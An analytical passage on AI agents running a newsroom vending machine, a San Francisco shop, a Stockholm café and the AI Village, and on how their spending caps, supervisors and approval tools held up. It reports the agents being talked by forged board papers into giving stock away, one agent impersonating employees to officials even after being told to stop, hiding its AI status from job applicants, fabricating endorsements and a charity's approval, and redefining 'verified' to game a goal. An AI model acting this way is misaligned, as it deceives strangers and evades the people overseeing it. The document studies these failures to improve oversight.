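Neither Stern nor Anthropic mentioned a cap on total spending. The $80 limit did not cap the total, because an agent can place many small orders, and the bankruptcy warning in Anthropic's original prompt could not block payments. The starting balance of $1,000 could have worked as a cap if software had blocked any order that exceeded the remaining balance, as it did in another of Andon Labs' shops. But the loss was more than $1,000, which suggests that the starting balance did not limit it. Someone may have added money, or the loss may have included bills for things other than stock.

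Even a perfectly enforced $80 limit would not have restricted the prices Claudius set. Once the shelves were full, Claudius could give away the stock without placing another order.

### The forged board papers

The second version also had a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which had approved most requests for leniency in Anthropic's offices. In the newsroom, it worked well at first. Stern could read the two agents' private chat, where Seymour reported that it had stopped the free promotion and was waiting for sales. Claudius went back to rejecting price cuts and special requests. The supervisor may have helped, but the underlying model had changed at the same time, and nobody tried the new model without a supervisor.

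Long then returned with a PDF that purported to show the business was a public-benefit corporation, a type of company with a social purpose alongside profit. Its stated mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. She also forged notes of a board meeting and named people in the Slack channel as board members. According to the notes, the board had suspended Seymour's "approval authorities" and all for-profit vending.

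Claudius reported this to Seymour as an apparent fabrication and an attempt to usurp its authority. Seymour agreed, and told Claudius not to obey anything in the notes and to demand that Long have one of four named colleagues confirm the meeting on record. Seymour wrote that its authority stood until someone proved otherwise.

The two agents kept discussing the matter, and Seymour eventually accepted the board's decision. Everything was free again.

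Both agents had spotted the forgery, so better detection would not have solved the problem. Nothing made their first judgement binding, and the same agent that had rejected the papers could reconsider them for as long as the conversation went on. If a report of suspected fraud had automatically frozen all prices until Andon Labs' staff unfroze them, Seymour could have reversed its judgement later without affecting the shop.

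Seymour's plan for checking the papers was also weak. It asked the person it suspected of fraud to supply four witnesses, and it would have accepted confirmation from any one of them. One was called Rob, presumably the Rob Barry who had invented the compliance rule. All four had good reason to vouch for the papers, but Stern did not report whether any of them did.

### Why the supervisor was a weak check

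A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone with different information. Seymour learned of the supposed board meeting from Claudius, which had learned of it from Long. Any further evidence Seymour asked for would also have come from the newsroom through Slack. Claudius and Seymour also ran on the same underlying model, so a story that convinced one was likely to convince the other.

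Seymour's authority was another weakness, because it apparently consisted only of text. Stern described no software that held back a price change until Seymour approved it. Long therefore only had to persuade Seymour that it no longer had the right to object, not that free snacks were good for business. As in the earlier vote for chief executive, the people in charge were at Anthropic and Andon Labs, and Andon Labs shut Claudius down at the end of the trial.

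A supervisor can be harder to fool if it sees less. It might receive only an item's cost, the proposed price and the shop's balance, and not the customers' messages. It would then reject a price of zero for the whole stock without ever reading about the supposed board. It would also reject some reasonable requests, such as a refund for spoiled food, because the reason would be in the messages. A person would have to handle those requests.

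Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested a different explanation to Stern. They thought Claudius may have unravelled because its context had filled up with conversations and instructions, so it lost track of its goals and rules more easily.

This explanation fits Long's 140 messages well. A crowded Slack channel had already caused trouble in the original design. Backlund told Latent Space that a single agent might have to jump between ten threads with different requests. Andon Labs' second version split Claudius into parallel branches that each handled a thread and shared some memory. If the newsroom had the same design, the change did not prevent the board coup. Nobody repeated the coup with a fresh context, so the effect of the long conversation is unknown. A fresh context might have kept the instruction to make a profit more prominent, but it would not have helped Seymour determine who was really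 on the board.

Graham also told Stern that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the public versions of Claude, so the reporters may have had an easier target than customers of an ordinary Claude product would. Stern considered the trial a disaster, but Graham saw enormous progress and said earlier models would have done far worse. The trial could not measure that progress because its second version introduced a newer model, a supervisor and a new purchasing rule at the same time.

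By June 2026, Andon Labs relied less on Seymour to restrain Claudius. Backlund said that with the latest Sonnet model, Claudius was generally better at not setting prices too low, so it needed a strict boss less. The agents had split the work, with Claudius handling daily requests and Seymour running new projects, such as a plan to sell a mystery box.

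## Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco and café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public. An agent called Luna ran Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and an agent called Mona ran Andon Café in Stockholm. The company thought that vending machines had become too easy for the best models, according to its launch post, as quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Both agents could place orders and write to strangers, mostly without asking anyone first. They wasted Andon Labs' money, but Mona's mistakes also took up the time of suppliers and public officials, whom a budget did not protect.

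### The agents' permissions

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on the shop and gave Luna the company's credit card. According to SFist, the agent had only two rules, to spend less than $100,000 and to turn a profit, and the founders did not expect the shop to be lucrative. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reported that Luna chose the concept and the stock, set the prices and commissioned a muralist. In April, Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described the shop's human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

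If the card had no limit of its own, the $100,000 limit was only an instruction, and an agent that lost track of its spending could have exceeded it. Separately, Andon Labs would owe three years' rent under the lease even if Luna never bought anything.

In a post written in Luna's voice, Andon Market said that Luna made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. Luna consulted "the Board", presumably people at Andon Labs, when a tool broke or when Luna lacked a capability or was unsure about strategy. In one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards and arranged to sell art on consignment, meaning the artist gets paid only after a sale.

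This relies on the agent to ask when it is in doubt, but an agent that orders far too much stock usually doesn't doubt the order. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported large unnecessary orders within the shop's first two weeks.

Mona had a smaller budget, just over $21,000, and equally short instructions. According to Daily Sabah, it was told to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details by itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. Because Mona could ask for tools, its scope could grow during the experiment. Anyone copying the design should record each addition, because a description of the agent's permissions written at the start may become outdated.

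| | Luna, San Francisco shop | Mona, Stockholm café |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Told to spend under $100,000 | Just over $21,000 |
| Ways to buy | Company credit card | Accounts with wholesalers, a grocery delivery service |
| Messages | Email, Slack, phone | Email, Slack, phone, job sites |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose two workers | Advertised, interviewed and chose two baristas |
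| Promises to outsiders | Consignment deals with artists | Supplier contracts, prepaid coffee, naming rights |
| Steps people kept | Signing the lease, employing the workers, carrying out a dismissal | Signing the lease, employing the workers |

### Who employed the staff

Luna and Mona hired people, whereas Claudius, in Anthropic's office, had only offered an employee a security job at less than the minimum wage. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quoted Andon Labs' account of Luna posting job listings and holding phone interviews. Fortune reported that Mona, the café's agent, also screened CVs and made offers by itself.

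Andon Labs made itself the legal employer at both businesses. It promised the shop's workers guaranteed pay, fair wages, and full legal protections. When it launched the shop, the company wrote that, "for now," no one's livelihood depended on an AI's judgment alone.

Guaranteed pay protects workers whatever the agent decides. Luna failed to schedule any staff for the shop's opening day, a mistake that could cost a worker paid by the shift a day's wages. With guaranteed pay, Andon Labs bears that cost instead.

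People who applied for the jobs and did not get them had no such protection. Luna did not tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Those candidates were considering a job without knowing that their manager would be an AI. Andon Labs could have taken this decision away from Luna by putting a disclosure in every advertisement and at the start of every call. Mona turned down applicants with PhDs because they had no experience with specialty coffee. That was a sensible criterion, but the applicants had still given their time to a hiring process that was partly an experiment.

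Guaranteed pay also does not determine how a manager treats its staff from day to day. Andon Labs reported that Mona often messaged the baristas at midnight, and that it asked them to buy supplies on their way to work with their own credit cards. A barista who agrees is lending money to the café, and no cap on Mona's budget can block the purchase because the charge goes to the barista's account. Andon Labs could have easily prevented this by giving the baristas a company card with a low limit.

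The arrangement's effect on the staff is hard to judge. *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reported that no direct harm had occurred but that the café had led to violations of labour rights. The summary was AI-generated and the OECD does not treat it as its official view, so it is weak evidence for either claim.

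Some of the staff liked their jobs. One barista told a Swedish local newspaper that Mona had not minded his dialect or his lack of a doctorate, and had cared only that he was nice and could make coffee. He also worried at every delivery because he never knew what Mona had ordered. Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reported that the San Francisco shop was losing money but its employees were content.

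### The first dismissal

Luna, the AI manager, recommended dismissing a worker, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. As the legal employer, Andon Labs had to take the final step in any case. But several news outlets reported in August 2026 that Luna had fired the worker. Mullick (2026) attributed the dismissal to the AI manager in *AI boss fires first human worker in San Francisco*, and Barmann wrote that the agent had decided on it.

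*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the shop's policy but had forgotten it, and needed a reminder before acting.

The reminder makes the case harder to interpret. Andon Labs had designed its safeguard for an agent that might treat workers too harshly, but this agent had been too lax by its own standards and moved towards dismissal only after it was reminded of the rules. If Andon Labs' staff gave the reminder, they had helped to prompt the recommendation they reviewed, and their review was less independent than it looks.

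A worker who is late for nearly three quarters of their shifts is also an easy case. Many human managers would have made the same decision much sooner. The reviewers agreed with Luna, so the episode doesn't show whether they would have stopped an unfair dismissal. A better test would be a recommendation that looks reasonable on the agent's figures but is wrong, such as one based on a rota that the agent had changed without telling the worker. Luna had already made scheduling errors, so this could easily happen. A reviewer would need the original messages about each shift and the worker's account, as well as Luna's count of late arrivals, to catch this mistake.

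### Mona's orders

Mona started well. When Andon Labs sent it the lease, it listed tasks in order of priority, including registering the food business, getting the landlord's approval and paying a $13,000 deposit on time, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It also opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers.

Daily ordering went much worse. During the first week of stocktaking, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. It bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because the fresh ones for the sandwiches kept spoiling. It also ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk. The baristas displayed the strangest items to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

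Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, blamed the model's limited context window. Quoted in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), she said that Mona forgot an earlier order once it dropped out of the text the model was working from. This fits the ten separate orders that Mona placed with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which cost $106 in delivery fees. It does not explain the eggs, because Mona would have needed to know what the kitchen contained, and a perfect record of past orders would not have helped with that.

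A spending cap would have caught very little of this, because each order was small. A program could have helped without relying on the model's memory. It could have held all orders to one supplier until the end of the day and sent them together, which would have saved most of the delivery fees. It could also have shown Mona the current stock and undelivered orders each time Mona tried to buy something.

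Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One of these arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on a day off to receive it. On other days there was no bread, and the baristas took sandwiches off the menu. A person who approves purchases can reject a bad order but may never notice that the agent failed to place one. A standing bread order that a person could adjust each week would have been a better safeguard here.

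The staff caught a mistake that a software check would probably have missed. When they told Mona that they could not cook the eggs, it suggested the café's high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. An agent that manages people can cause physical harm just by giving an instruction. The baristas knew the oven and were willing to contradict their manager, but a nervous new employee might have followed the suggestion.

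### Whether the budget was a limit

The café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks and about $9,000 in its first two months. After the first two weeks, average weekly sales fell to less than a third of their earlier level. The café had attracted press coverage and curious visitors when it opened, so early sales were a poor guide to how well Mona could run an ordinary café.

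Mona spent about $15,000 with suppliers over the same two months, about $6,000 more than the café took in, before wages and rent. Some of the stock was still on the shelves, but much of that was napkins and gloves that a small café would take a long time to use.

By mid-May less than $5,000 of the original budget remained, although much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. The café was still open in November. Sales may have replenished the budget for a while, but by then they were so low that Andon Labs was probably covering some of the costs. A budget that the operator tops up helps measure losses, but it caps them only if someone has decided beforehand when to stop adding money.

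### Deals made by email

Members of the public could also write to Mona with offers. A customer who wanted to give away free coffee paid $952 for 300 QR codes, each redeemable for one cup. A start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. Both were among Mona's better deals.

They also created obligations. The café had to serve up to 300 coffees it had already been paid for, even if the price of beans rose or the experiment ended. As with the vending machine's $50,000 of store credit, a check on outgoing payments would have missed this promise. In June, Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) described a booking for a 150-person event, which would commit the baristas' time as well as the café's stock.

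Mona also made concessions to strangers after a single unsolicited email, whereas the Wall Street Journal's reporter needed more than 140 messages to talk Claudius into its first giveaway. The comparison is rough, since Mona ran on a different model and an email asking for a favour is not always a trick. Still, it suggests that a test built around elaborate deception can miss a simpler weakness, which is that a friendly agent with a public address may just agree to the many polite requests it will get.

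Andon Labs could have let Mona negotiate freely but made every agreement conditional on a person's confirmation. Mona would have had to state this condition clearly in its emails to the other party. Otherwise the customer might reasonably believe the deal was done, and rejecting it later would break a promise.

### The police, the licensing office and BankID

Andon Labs moved the experiment to Sweden partly to "add European bureaucracy", according to its café post, which lukaspetersson quotes in *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. Many Swedish public services are online, which suits an agent, but many also require BankID, an electronic identity that Swedish banks issue to individuals for logging in and signing documents.

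Because Mona was not a person, it could not hold a BankID. It could not use any service that required one unless a person logged in. This was an enforced limit that Andon Labs had not designed.

The police service for outdoor seating permits did not require BankID, so Mona applied by itself. It included a sketch of the seating area that it had generated without having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit.

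An identity check would have made a named person responsible for the sketch and given them a reason to compare it with the street outside. It would not necessarily have improved the sketch, because an employee could have logged in, uploaded the file and signed without looking at it. BankID also inconveniences the experimenter, because it stops good applications along with bad ones and someone has to be available to log in.

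Email has no comparable check. Mona emailed the city's alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it did so again under another employee's name.

Mona may have taken the instruction to apply only to the first colleague, or it may have forgotten it, as it forgot its orders. Either way, the limit set by instruction soon failed. The officials did not know they were dealing with an AI agent. The employees were also at risk, because a licensing office might hold them to statements they had never read.

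The email tool could have ended every message with a fixed signature that identified the sender as an AI agent and named a responsible person. Mona might still have signed an employee's name above it, so the tool would also have needed to hold any draft that ended with a staff member's name. Such a filter is easy to write and would seldom delay a legitimate message.

When Mona noticed a mistake in an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY", asking to cancel or change it. The supplier's staff had to read them, work out which one was current and perhaps unpack an order. A spending limit would not have discouraged Mona from sending these emails, because they could save Andon Labs money. Holding each order for half an hour before sending it would have let Mona correct some of its mistakes without involving the supplier.

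### Willison's objection and Andon Labs' defence

Simon Willison (2026) objected to the café because of the permit sketch and the supplier emails. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, written in May 2026, he called the experiments interesting but thought it unethical to run ones that "affect real-world systems and steal time from people". He considered the sketch and the supplier emails worse than the AI Village thank-you emails, which had only been unwanted. A supplier has to act on a mistaken order, and the police have to process an application. He therefore called for a human operator in the loop.

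One reply is that small business owners also submit bad drawings and change their orders at the last minute. Permit offices have procedures for sending forms back, and suppliers can charge for changes or drop a troublesome customer. This is a fair point about a single café, whose sketch took up perhaps a few minutes of a police employee's time.

It works less well for the police than for suppliers, because a public office cannot turn away a difficult applicant or bill them for the extra time. The effort an application takes also gives officials some protection, since a person who has to measure a pavement and draw the tables will not usually submit ten careless versions. An agent can produce another sketch in seconds, so the official may spend more time on the application than the applicant did.

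Andon Labs defended the café as a controlled environment for exposing the failures of AI agents before they operate without oversight, and denied that it was a commercial venture, PYMNTS reported. Hanna Petersson told the Associated Press that the company wanted to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people and runs a business. If businesses are going to give agents such work anyway, it is better to learn about false signatures from a small café that publishes its mistakes than from a large company that does not.

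This is a good argument for giving Mona a café, but it does not show that the sketch had to reach the police. Mona had already made the mistake when it drew the sketch. A reviewer could have saved the sketch, sent it back for correction and published the same story, much as Andon Labs did with the vending agent's email to MIT.

Some findings require the message to go out. If a person had corrected the sketch, nobody would have seen how the police responded or how Mona dealt with the rejection. Review could also distort the results, since staff who quietly fix the worst emails make the agent look more competent than it is. Experimenters can avoid that distortion by logging each draft before anyone changes it, but the log won't show how outsiders would have responded to the original. To observe that response, they could tell the permit office about the experiment in advance and invite it to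 take part. Officials who agreed would no longer be bystanders, though they might treat the application differently.

Review is also more of a burden for some messages than for others. Mona dealt with suppliers constantly and was already missing their deadlines, so a reviewer who took a day to approve an order could have left the café without bread. Applications to the police and the licensing department were much rarer and less urgent. Reviewing them would have addressed much of Willison's objection with very little disruption to the experiment.

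The word "controlled" is therefore only partly accurate. Andon Labs controlled the lease, the employment contracts and the money, but had little control over what Mona sent to people outside the company, who bore the consequences.

### Later results

The café had switched from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the time Nextgov/FCW visited in June, and Andon Labs announced the change in July. The sales and spending figures for the first two months may therefore cover both models. Every limit set by instructions also needs retesting after a change of model, because the new model may interpret the same wording differently. BankID and the employment contracts work the same way under any model.

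Trade did not recover. In a November article, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, Tuutti (2026) reported that the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded revenue. A limit on supplier orders does not cover these fees, which grow as the agent reads and writes more. Some obvious remedies for Mona's mistakes, such as having it recheck each order or adding a second agent to supervise it, would increase the fees.

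The San Francisco shop was also losing money. In April, Luna had said the shop could turn a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a September report by the news site SFGate, which visited the shop and found no customers and nothing useful to buy.

That same month, Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to others. New operators may get the same software, but Andon Labs, as the employer, had guaranteed the wages, and its staff handled the dismissal. A business that uses the platform to manage workers would have to make its own guarantees to them and find its own staff to review the agent's decisions. It may also be less patient with an agent that loses money and have less reason to publish what went wrong.

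## AI Village: agents with their own email accounts

The nonprofit Sage has run AI Village since 1 April 2025, and anyone can watch what the agents do. Sage gives them computers, email accounts and a new goal most weeks, rather than a business to manage. At first they could apparently write to anyone. They sent hundreds of unwanted emails in late 2025, so Sage told them to stop. In April 2026 it began requiring them to ask for approval before contacting people, but both rules depended on the agents choosing to follow them.

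### Open-ended goals and few limits

Binksmith described the set-up in *How the AI Village works* (June 2026). Each agent has a Linux computer connected to the internet and can install any software. Sage's server carries out each click or keystroke that the model requests and sends back a screenshot. Each agent also has a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail, and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

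Many websites let people sign in with a Google account, and agents have used theirs to join Twitter, the newsletter site Substack and Printful, a company that prints and ships merchandise. This let them post in more places without Sage granting any new permission.

Sage wanted this openness. The 2025 essay *My pitch for the AI Village* called the project a kind of "anti-benchmark" because nobody breaks the agents' problems into smaller tasks for them. The first four agents raised $1,984 for charity. Agents later organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended.

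The clearest enforced limit at the start was time. The agents ran for about two hours each weekday and could not act outside those hours. Until August 2025, viewers could write in the group chat, where they sometimes helped a stuck agent continue or sent an agent on a pointless errand. Sage's staff watched but rarely intervened.

Other companies also limited the agents, according to the project timeline on Sage's website, AI Digest. Claude models wrote the timeline's summaries, which Sage warns may contain mistakes. Twitter suspended one Gemini agent, which had accidentally tweeted its password while looking for technical support. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, hindered the agents when they tried to recruit people for an experiment. Reddit's limits protected only its own users, and when the agents could not get a campaign onto the site in October 2025,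 they emailed more than 50 charities instead.

### About 300 emails to charities and journalists

The agents sent the charity emails while working on a goal to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the Claude agents set out to promote it. For their next goal, the agents made a daily puzzle game and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about it.

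Tekofsky reported in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (November 2025) that four Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most contained errors or made-up claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Willison quoted an earlier version of the post, which said the agents had "sent" about 300. The number of attempts is a better measure of what the agents would do without a limit, while the number delivered is a better measure of how many people they bothered.

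The charity Heifer International sent two rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The agents exaggerated this claim as they repeated it in later emails. Sonnet 4.5 told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, but another agent had done that test. Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world, although its own notes recorded the rejection.

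Heifer was a bystander, but its staff had to answer the agents' emails, and the agents then used its name to persuade other charities. A rule against writing to Heifer again would not have prevented this second harm.

The puzzle campaign went wrong more gradually. Most of the Claude agents wrote accurate emails at first, then started making things up after five or ten. One claimed that many teachers already used the game, and another made up testimonials. An experimenter who checked the first three emails and then let an agent continue alone could easily have missed this. A random sample from the whole campaign would have been a better check.

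Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all accurate. GPT-5 also wrote seven but included made-up endorsements. Seven emails from each model are too few to conclude that either was safer than the Claude agents, which might have looked much better if they had stopped at seven.

### A week of thank-you notes

On 22 December 2025 Binksmith gave ten agents the goal of doing "random acts of kindness". In his message, which AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces, he asked the agents to do as many acts as they could by the end of the week, for a variety of people, and said an act would count only if they got confirmation that somebody appreciated it.

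The agents mostly sent thank-you emails. On the first day Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11, largely to software developers and people who work on AI. Their running total of "verified" acts reached 118 on Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day. "Verified" meant only that the email had been sent, which the agents checked by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and confirming that the Sent folder had gained one email.

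By Christmas Day the agents had one confirmed warm reply, from a woman with a chair-caning business in Canada. GPT-5.2 emailed The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills to researchers, to thank its staff and tell them they need not reply. This was considerate, but it also made the email unlikely to count toward what Binksmith had asked for.

The confirmation rule could have limited the agents' emails if Sage's software had enforced it. For example, the server could have let each agent send five emails and then blocked any more until a recipient replied favourably, which would have stopped the agents early on the first day. As an instruction, the rule had little effect because the agents substituted a test they could pass without anyone's help.

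### The message to Rob Pike

Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, received one of these emails on Christmas Day. He posted it online and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

Willison reconstructed the events from Sage's published transcripts. Opus 4.5 found Pike's email address at 18:37 UTC by adding ".patch" to the web address of one of his code changes on GitHub. This displays the author's email address even if their profile hides it. One working session ended after the agent had entered the address, the next after it had typed the subject, and a third after it had typed the message. It clicked Send at about 18:43.

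In the autumn, most of the agents' emails had reached no one because the agents had invented the addresses. That protection lasted only while the agents were bad at finding people, and they improved within weeks. Nobody was assigned to check drafts, though the one to Pike sat unsent for several minutes, long enough for a reviewer to stop it.

The email's signature gave the model's name and the project's web address. A notice below told Pike that he was dealing with an AI system, that Sage publishes such conversations by default and that he should not share anything private. Pike was better informed than the officials contacted by Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, which had signed its messages to them with employees' names.

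The notice didn't make the email more welcome, and it left the recipient to protect his own privacy. It also didn't include a person to complain to. Some readers blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment, because the email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5". A line such as "Sage, a nonprofit, runs this agent", with a staff member's address, would have prevented that confusion and given the recipient someone to complain to.

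Two other developers complained to the agents directly. Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people was not a kindness and asked the agents to confirm that they had discussed it. Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, replied "Stop."

AI Digest's summary probably gives the wrong time for these complaints. It dates them to 18:10 on Christmas Day, half an hour before the email to Pike, which would mean that Opus 4.5 carried on after two people had objected. But Willison's transcript shows that the agent didn't email van Rossum until 18:28. The agents also described the complaints as support for a new policy that Binksmith didn't announce until the next day.

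### Who should decide to contact a stranger

Willison thought that Tekofsky's post about the autumn emails had missed the point by concentrating on mistakes. He wrote that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that his objection was to letting them send unsolicited email without human review. He argued that contacting a stranger should remain a "uniquely human decision, driven by human judgement".

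The email to Pike is a good test of this distinction because it was polite and its praise was broadly deserved. A reviewer who checked only the facts would probably have approved it. To stop it, the reviewer would also have had to ask whether Pike wanted a thank-you email from an AI agent.

Binksmith answered that Sage's research needed real contact with the world. He added that Sage had not yet worked out what to do about the emails because the agents had not emailed many people until recently. That is a weak excuse, since Sage had published its account of the 300 attempted emails five weeks earlier. He conceded that Sage should probably have changed the prompt even earlier, when the agents began emailing organisations during the poverty goal.

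His main argument is stronger for some goals than for others. An agent that organises an event has to write to venues, and one that runs a shop has to deal with customers. But Sage could have used unsent drafts of the thank-you notes to assess most of what interested it, such as who the agents chose to thank and what they wrote.

Drafts would not have shown how people felt about receiving the emails, though. Binksmith said the reaction was more negative than Sage had predicted, so Sage did learn from the real emails. Volunteers who had signed up for messages from an AI agent might well have been pleased, leading Sage to the wrong conclusion. But Sage learned this by imposing on people who had never agreed to take part.

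It is also unclear how much the agents decided for themselves. A person had told them to be kind to as many people as possible and to get confirmation from each one, which would be hard to do without contacting strangers. Sage had not forbidden them to email people. Binksmith had chosen the activity, but the agents chose the recipients, so no human had considered whether Pike in particular should get an email. Willison's proposal would have put a person in charge of choosing the recipients.

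### A ban on unsolicited email

On 26 December Sage told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. It added the rule to their prompt and sent it in the chat.

The prompt was a better place than the chat. About every 40 actions, Sage encourages an agent to write down what it wants to remember and start afresh. The server supplies the basic prompt again each time, but a chat message survives only if the agent includes it in its notes. Agents forget important things, and one stopped using Twitter because it forgot it had an account.

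The agents stopped emailing and began preparing contributions to open-source software as their new acts of kindness. Thirty-seven minutes after the first rule, Binksmith added another, against comments and pull requests on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. The project's maintainers have to review it before accepting or rejecting it, which usually takes much longer than deleting a thank-you email.

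The first rule was too narrow because it referred only to email, while Sage was concerned about the burden on strangers. "Don't contact people who have not contacted you" would have covered GitHub without an amendment. An instruction can be that broad because the agent interprets it. A software filter has to identify each kind of message separately, which is difficult on a computer where the agent can install anything.

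Willison had accepted the instruction because an agent could open another email account, but that doesn't make an instruction sufficient. Sage could have kept its rule and also restricted whom the Gmail accounts could write to. An agent that ignored the rule would then have had to get past another company's sign-up checks, and the attempt would have been easy to spot in the transcript. However, the restriction would also have blocked emails to venues and customers during other goals, unless somebody kept changing the settings.

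The agents responded well to the ban that day. They wrote a guide to "consent-centric kindness" and built a web form, suggested by a member of the public, where people could ask for help. They asked Binksmith for approval and spent the afternoon checking for his answer, which didn't come. This is encouraging, but the evidence is from a single day, when the rule was new and the whole group was discussing it.

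### Other routes in spring 2026

In March 2026 Sage gave the agents a week to interact with AI agents outside the Village and let them choose how. According to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), they opened more than 20 issues (public messages about a project) on other people's GitHub pages within half an hour. Sage may have lifted its ban on GitHub comments by then, or the agents may have assumed that the new goal overrode it. An operator that changes an agent's task every week should state each time which old rules still apply.

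An AI agent's GitHub page usually belongs to a person, who may get a notification for each new issue. So a goal that concerned only AIs could still take up people's time. How much time is hard to establish because the agents repeatedly reported opening issues that didn't exist. The agents had to go back over more than 30 supposed attempts to find out which were real.

The same week, the agents wrote a comment on an AI identity framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute. Email quarantines and website errors delayed the comment by stopping the agents from submitting it themselves, but an outside agent and its human companion helped get it in.

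In early April the agents began raising money for Doctors Without Borders. One posted progress reports on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do good effectively, under the name Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026). Another promoted the campaign there as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (bot). Readers could see immediately from the account names that an AI had written the posts, whereas Pike had found the notice at the bottom of his email. Readers can also scroll past a forum post, unlike an email, but the forum's moderators still have to decide whether they want such posts.

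### The approval tool

On 14 April 2026, Sage introduced a tool for agents to request approval for unsolicited outreach. An agent enters the recipient and the proposed message, and a staff member approves or denies the request. Agents need approval to contact real people or post on websites meant mainly for humans. They don't need it to contact other AIs or reply to anyone who wrote to them first.

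Staff approve a message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explained that the agents often overestimated this value or did not consider it. The email to Pike would presumably have failed this test, although it was polite and honest. Within four months, Sage had largely come to agree with Willison about first contact.

A person decides whether to approve a request, but the tool relies on the agent to follow that decision. After a denial, the agent is "prompted not to perform the outreach". Binksmith describes nothing that would stop it from opening Gmail and sending the message anyway, or from never making a request. Anthropic's office shop had a firmer restriction in its second phase, when Claudius had no way to pay.

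Sage could narrow this gap without blocking anything. Every evening, a program could compare each agent's Sent folder with the approved requests and report any unapproved first contact or any message that differed from the approved text. This would come too late for the first recipient, but it might prevent many later emails. It would not cover messages sent through websites or an account that Sage didn't know about.

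The approval process also caused problems. A bug lost every request made on the first day, and Tekofsky fixed it on the second. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* lists slow approvals among the campaign's difficulties. The agents raised $510, about a quarter of the previous year's total.

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributed that fall mainly to people being less excited about following the agents, so the tool shouldn't be blamed for most of it. Viewers could no longer join the chat, and AI agents had become less of a novelty. The agents had also spent much of their effort promoting the campaign to other AIs, which gave little.

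Agents needed no approval to contact other AIs, and one of them, Claude Opus, posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents that had 37 writers. Tekofsky traced the interest in other AIs to the week in March, so the exemption may not have caused it. The comments could still have affected people, because somebody has to run and pay for such a platform, and the other writers' owners might have wanted to use it. A daily limit on posts per site would have protected these people better than a rule based on whether the recipient is human.

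### Whether the agents kept to the rules

Sage has given no figure for how often agents contacted people without permission after December 2025. Tekofsky mentioned that Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to post on the discussion sites Hacker News and LessWrong during the fundraiser. She didn't say whether the model had approval or whether the tool existed yet, so the attempt is not clear evidence of a breach.

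Staff have also had more and more to supervise. Four agents running for two hours each weekday produced about 40 hours of activity a week. By July 2026, according to AI Village's introduction for new subscribers, the agents were running for eight hours a day, and by August there were 27 of them in the main group. If all of them ran for the full eight hours, they produced more than 1,000 hours of activity a week. Binksmith had already admitted in June that Sage's staff missed a great deal. Sage releases the transcripts to researchers, who could count unapproved messages themselves.

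Requiring approval only for an agent's first message also leaves its later agreements unreviewed. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists a first-person account of borrowing 5,000 in play money from a stranger, betting it all on tennis and refusing to pay it back. In August 2026, apparently because of this loan, users of the play-money forecasting site Manifold Markets wrote to Claude Opus 4.5 with ways for Claude Opus 4.6 to settle its debt. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, recounts how Opus 4.5 interpreted one of these offers as an attempt to manipulate it. The stakes were low because the loan was in play money, but exempting replies from approval would also let an agent negotiate a real loan, since every message after the first would be a reply.

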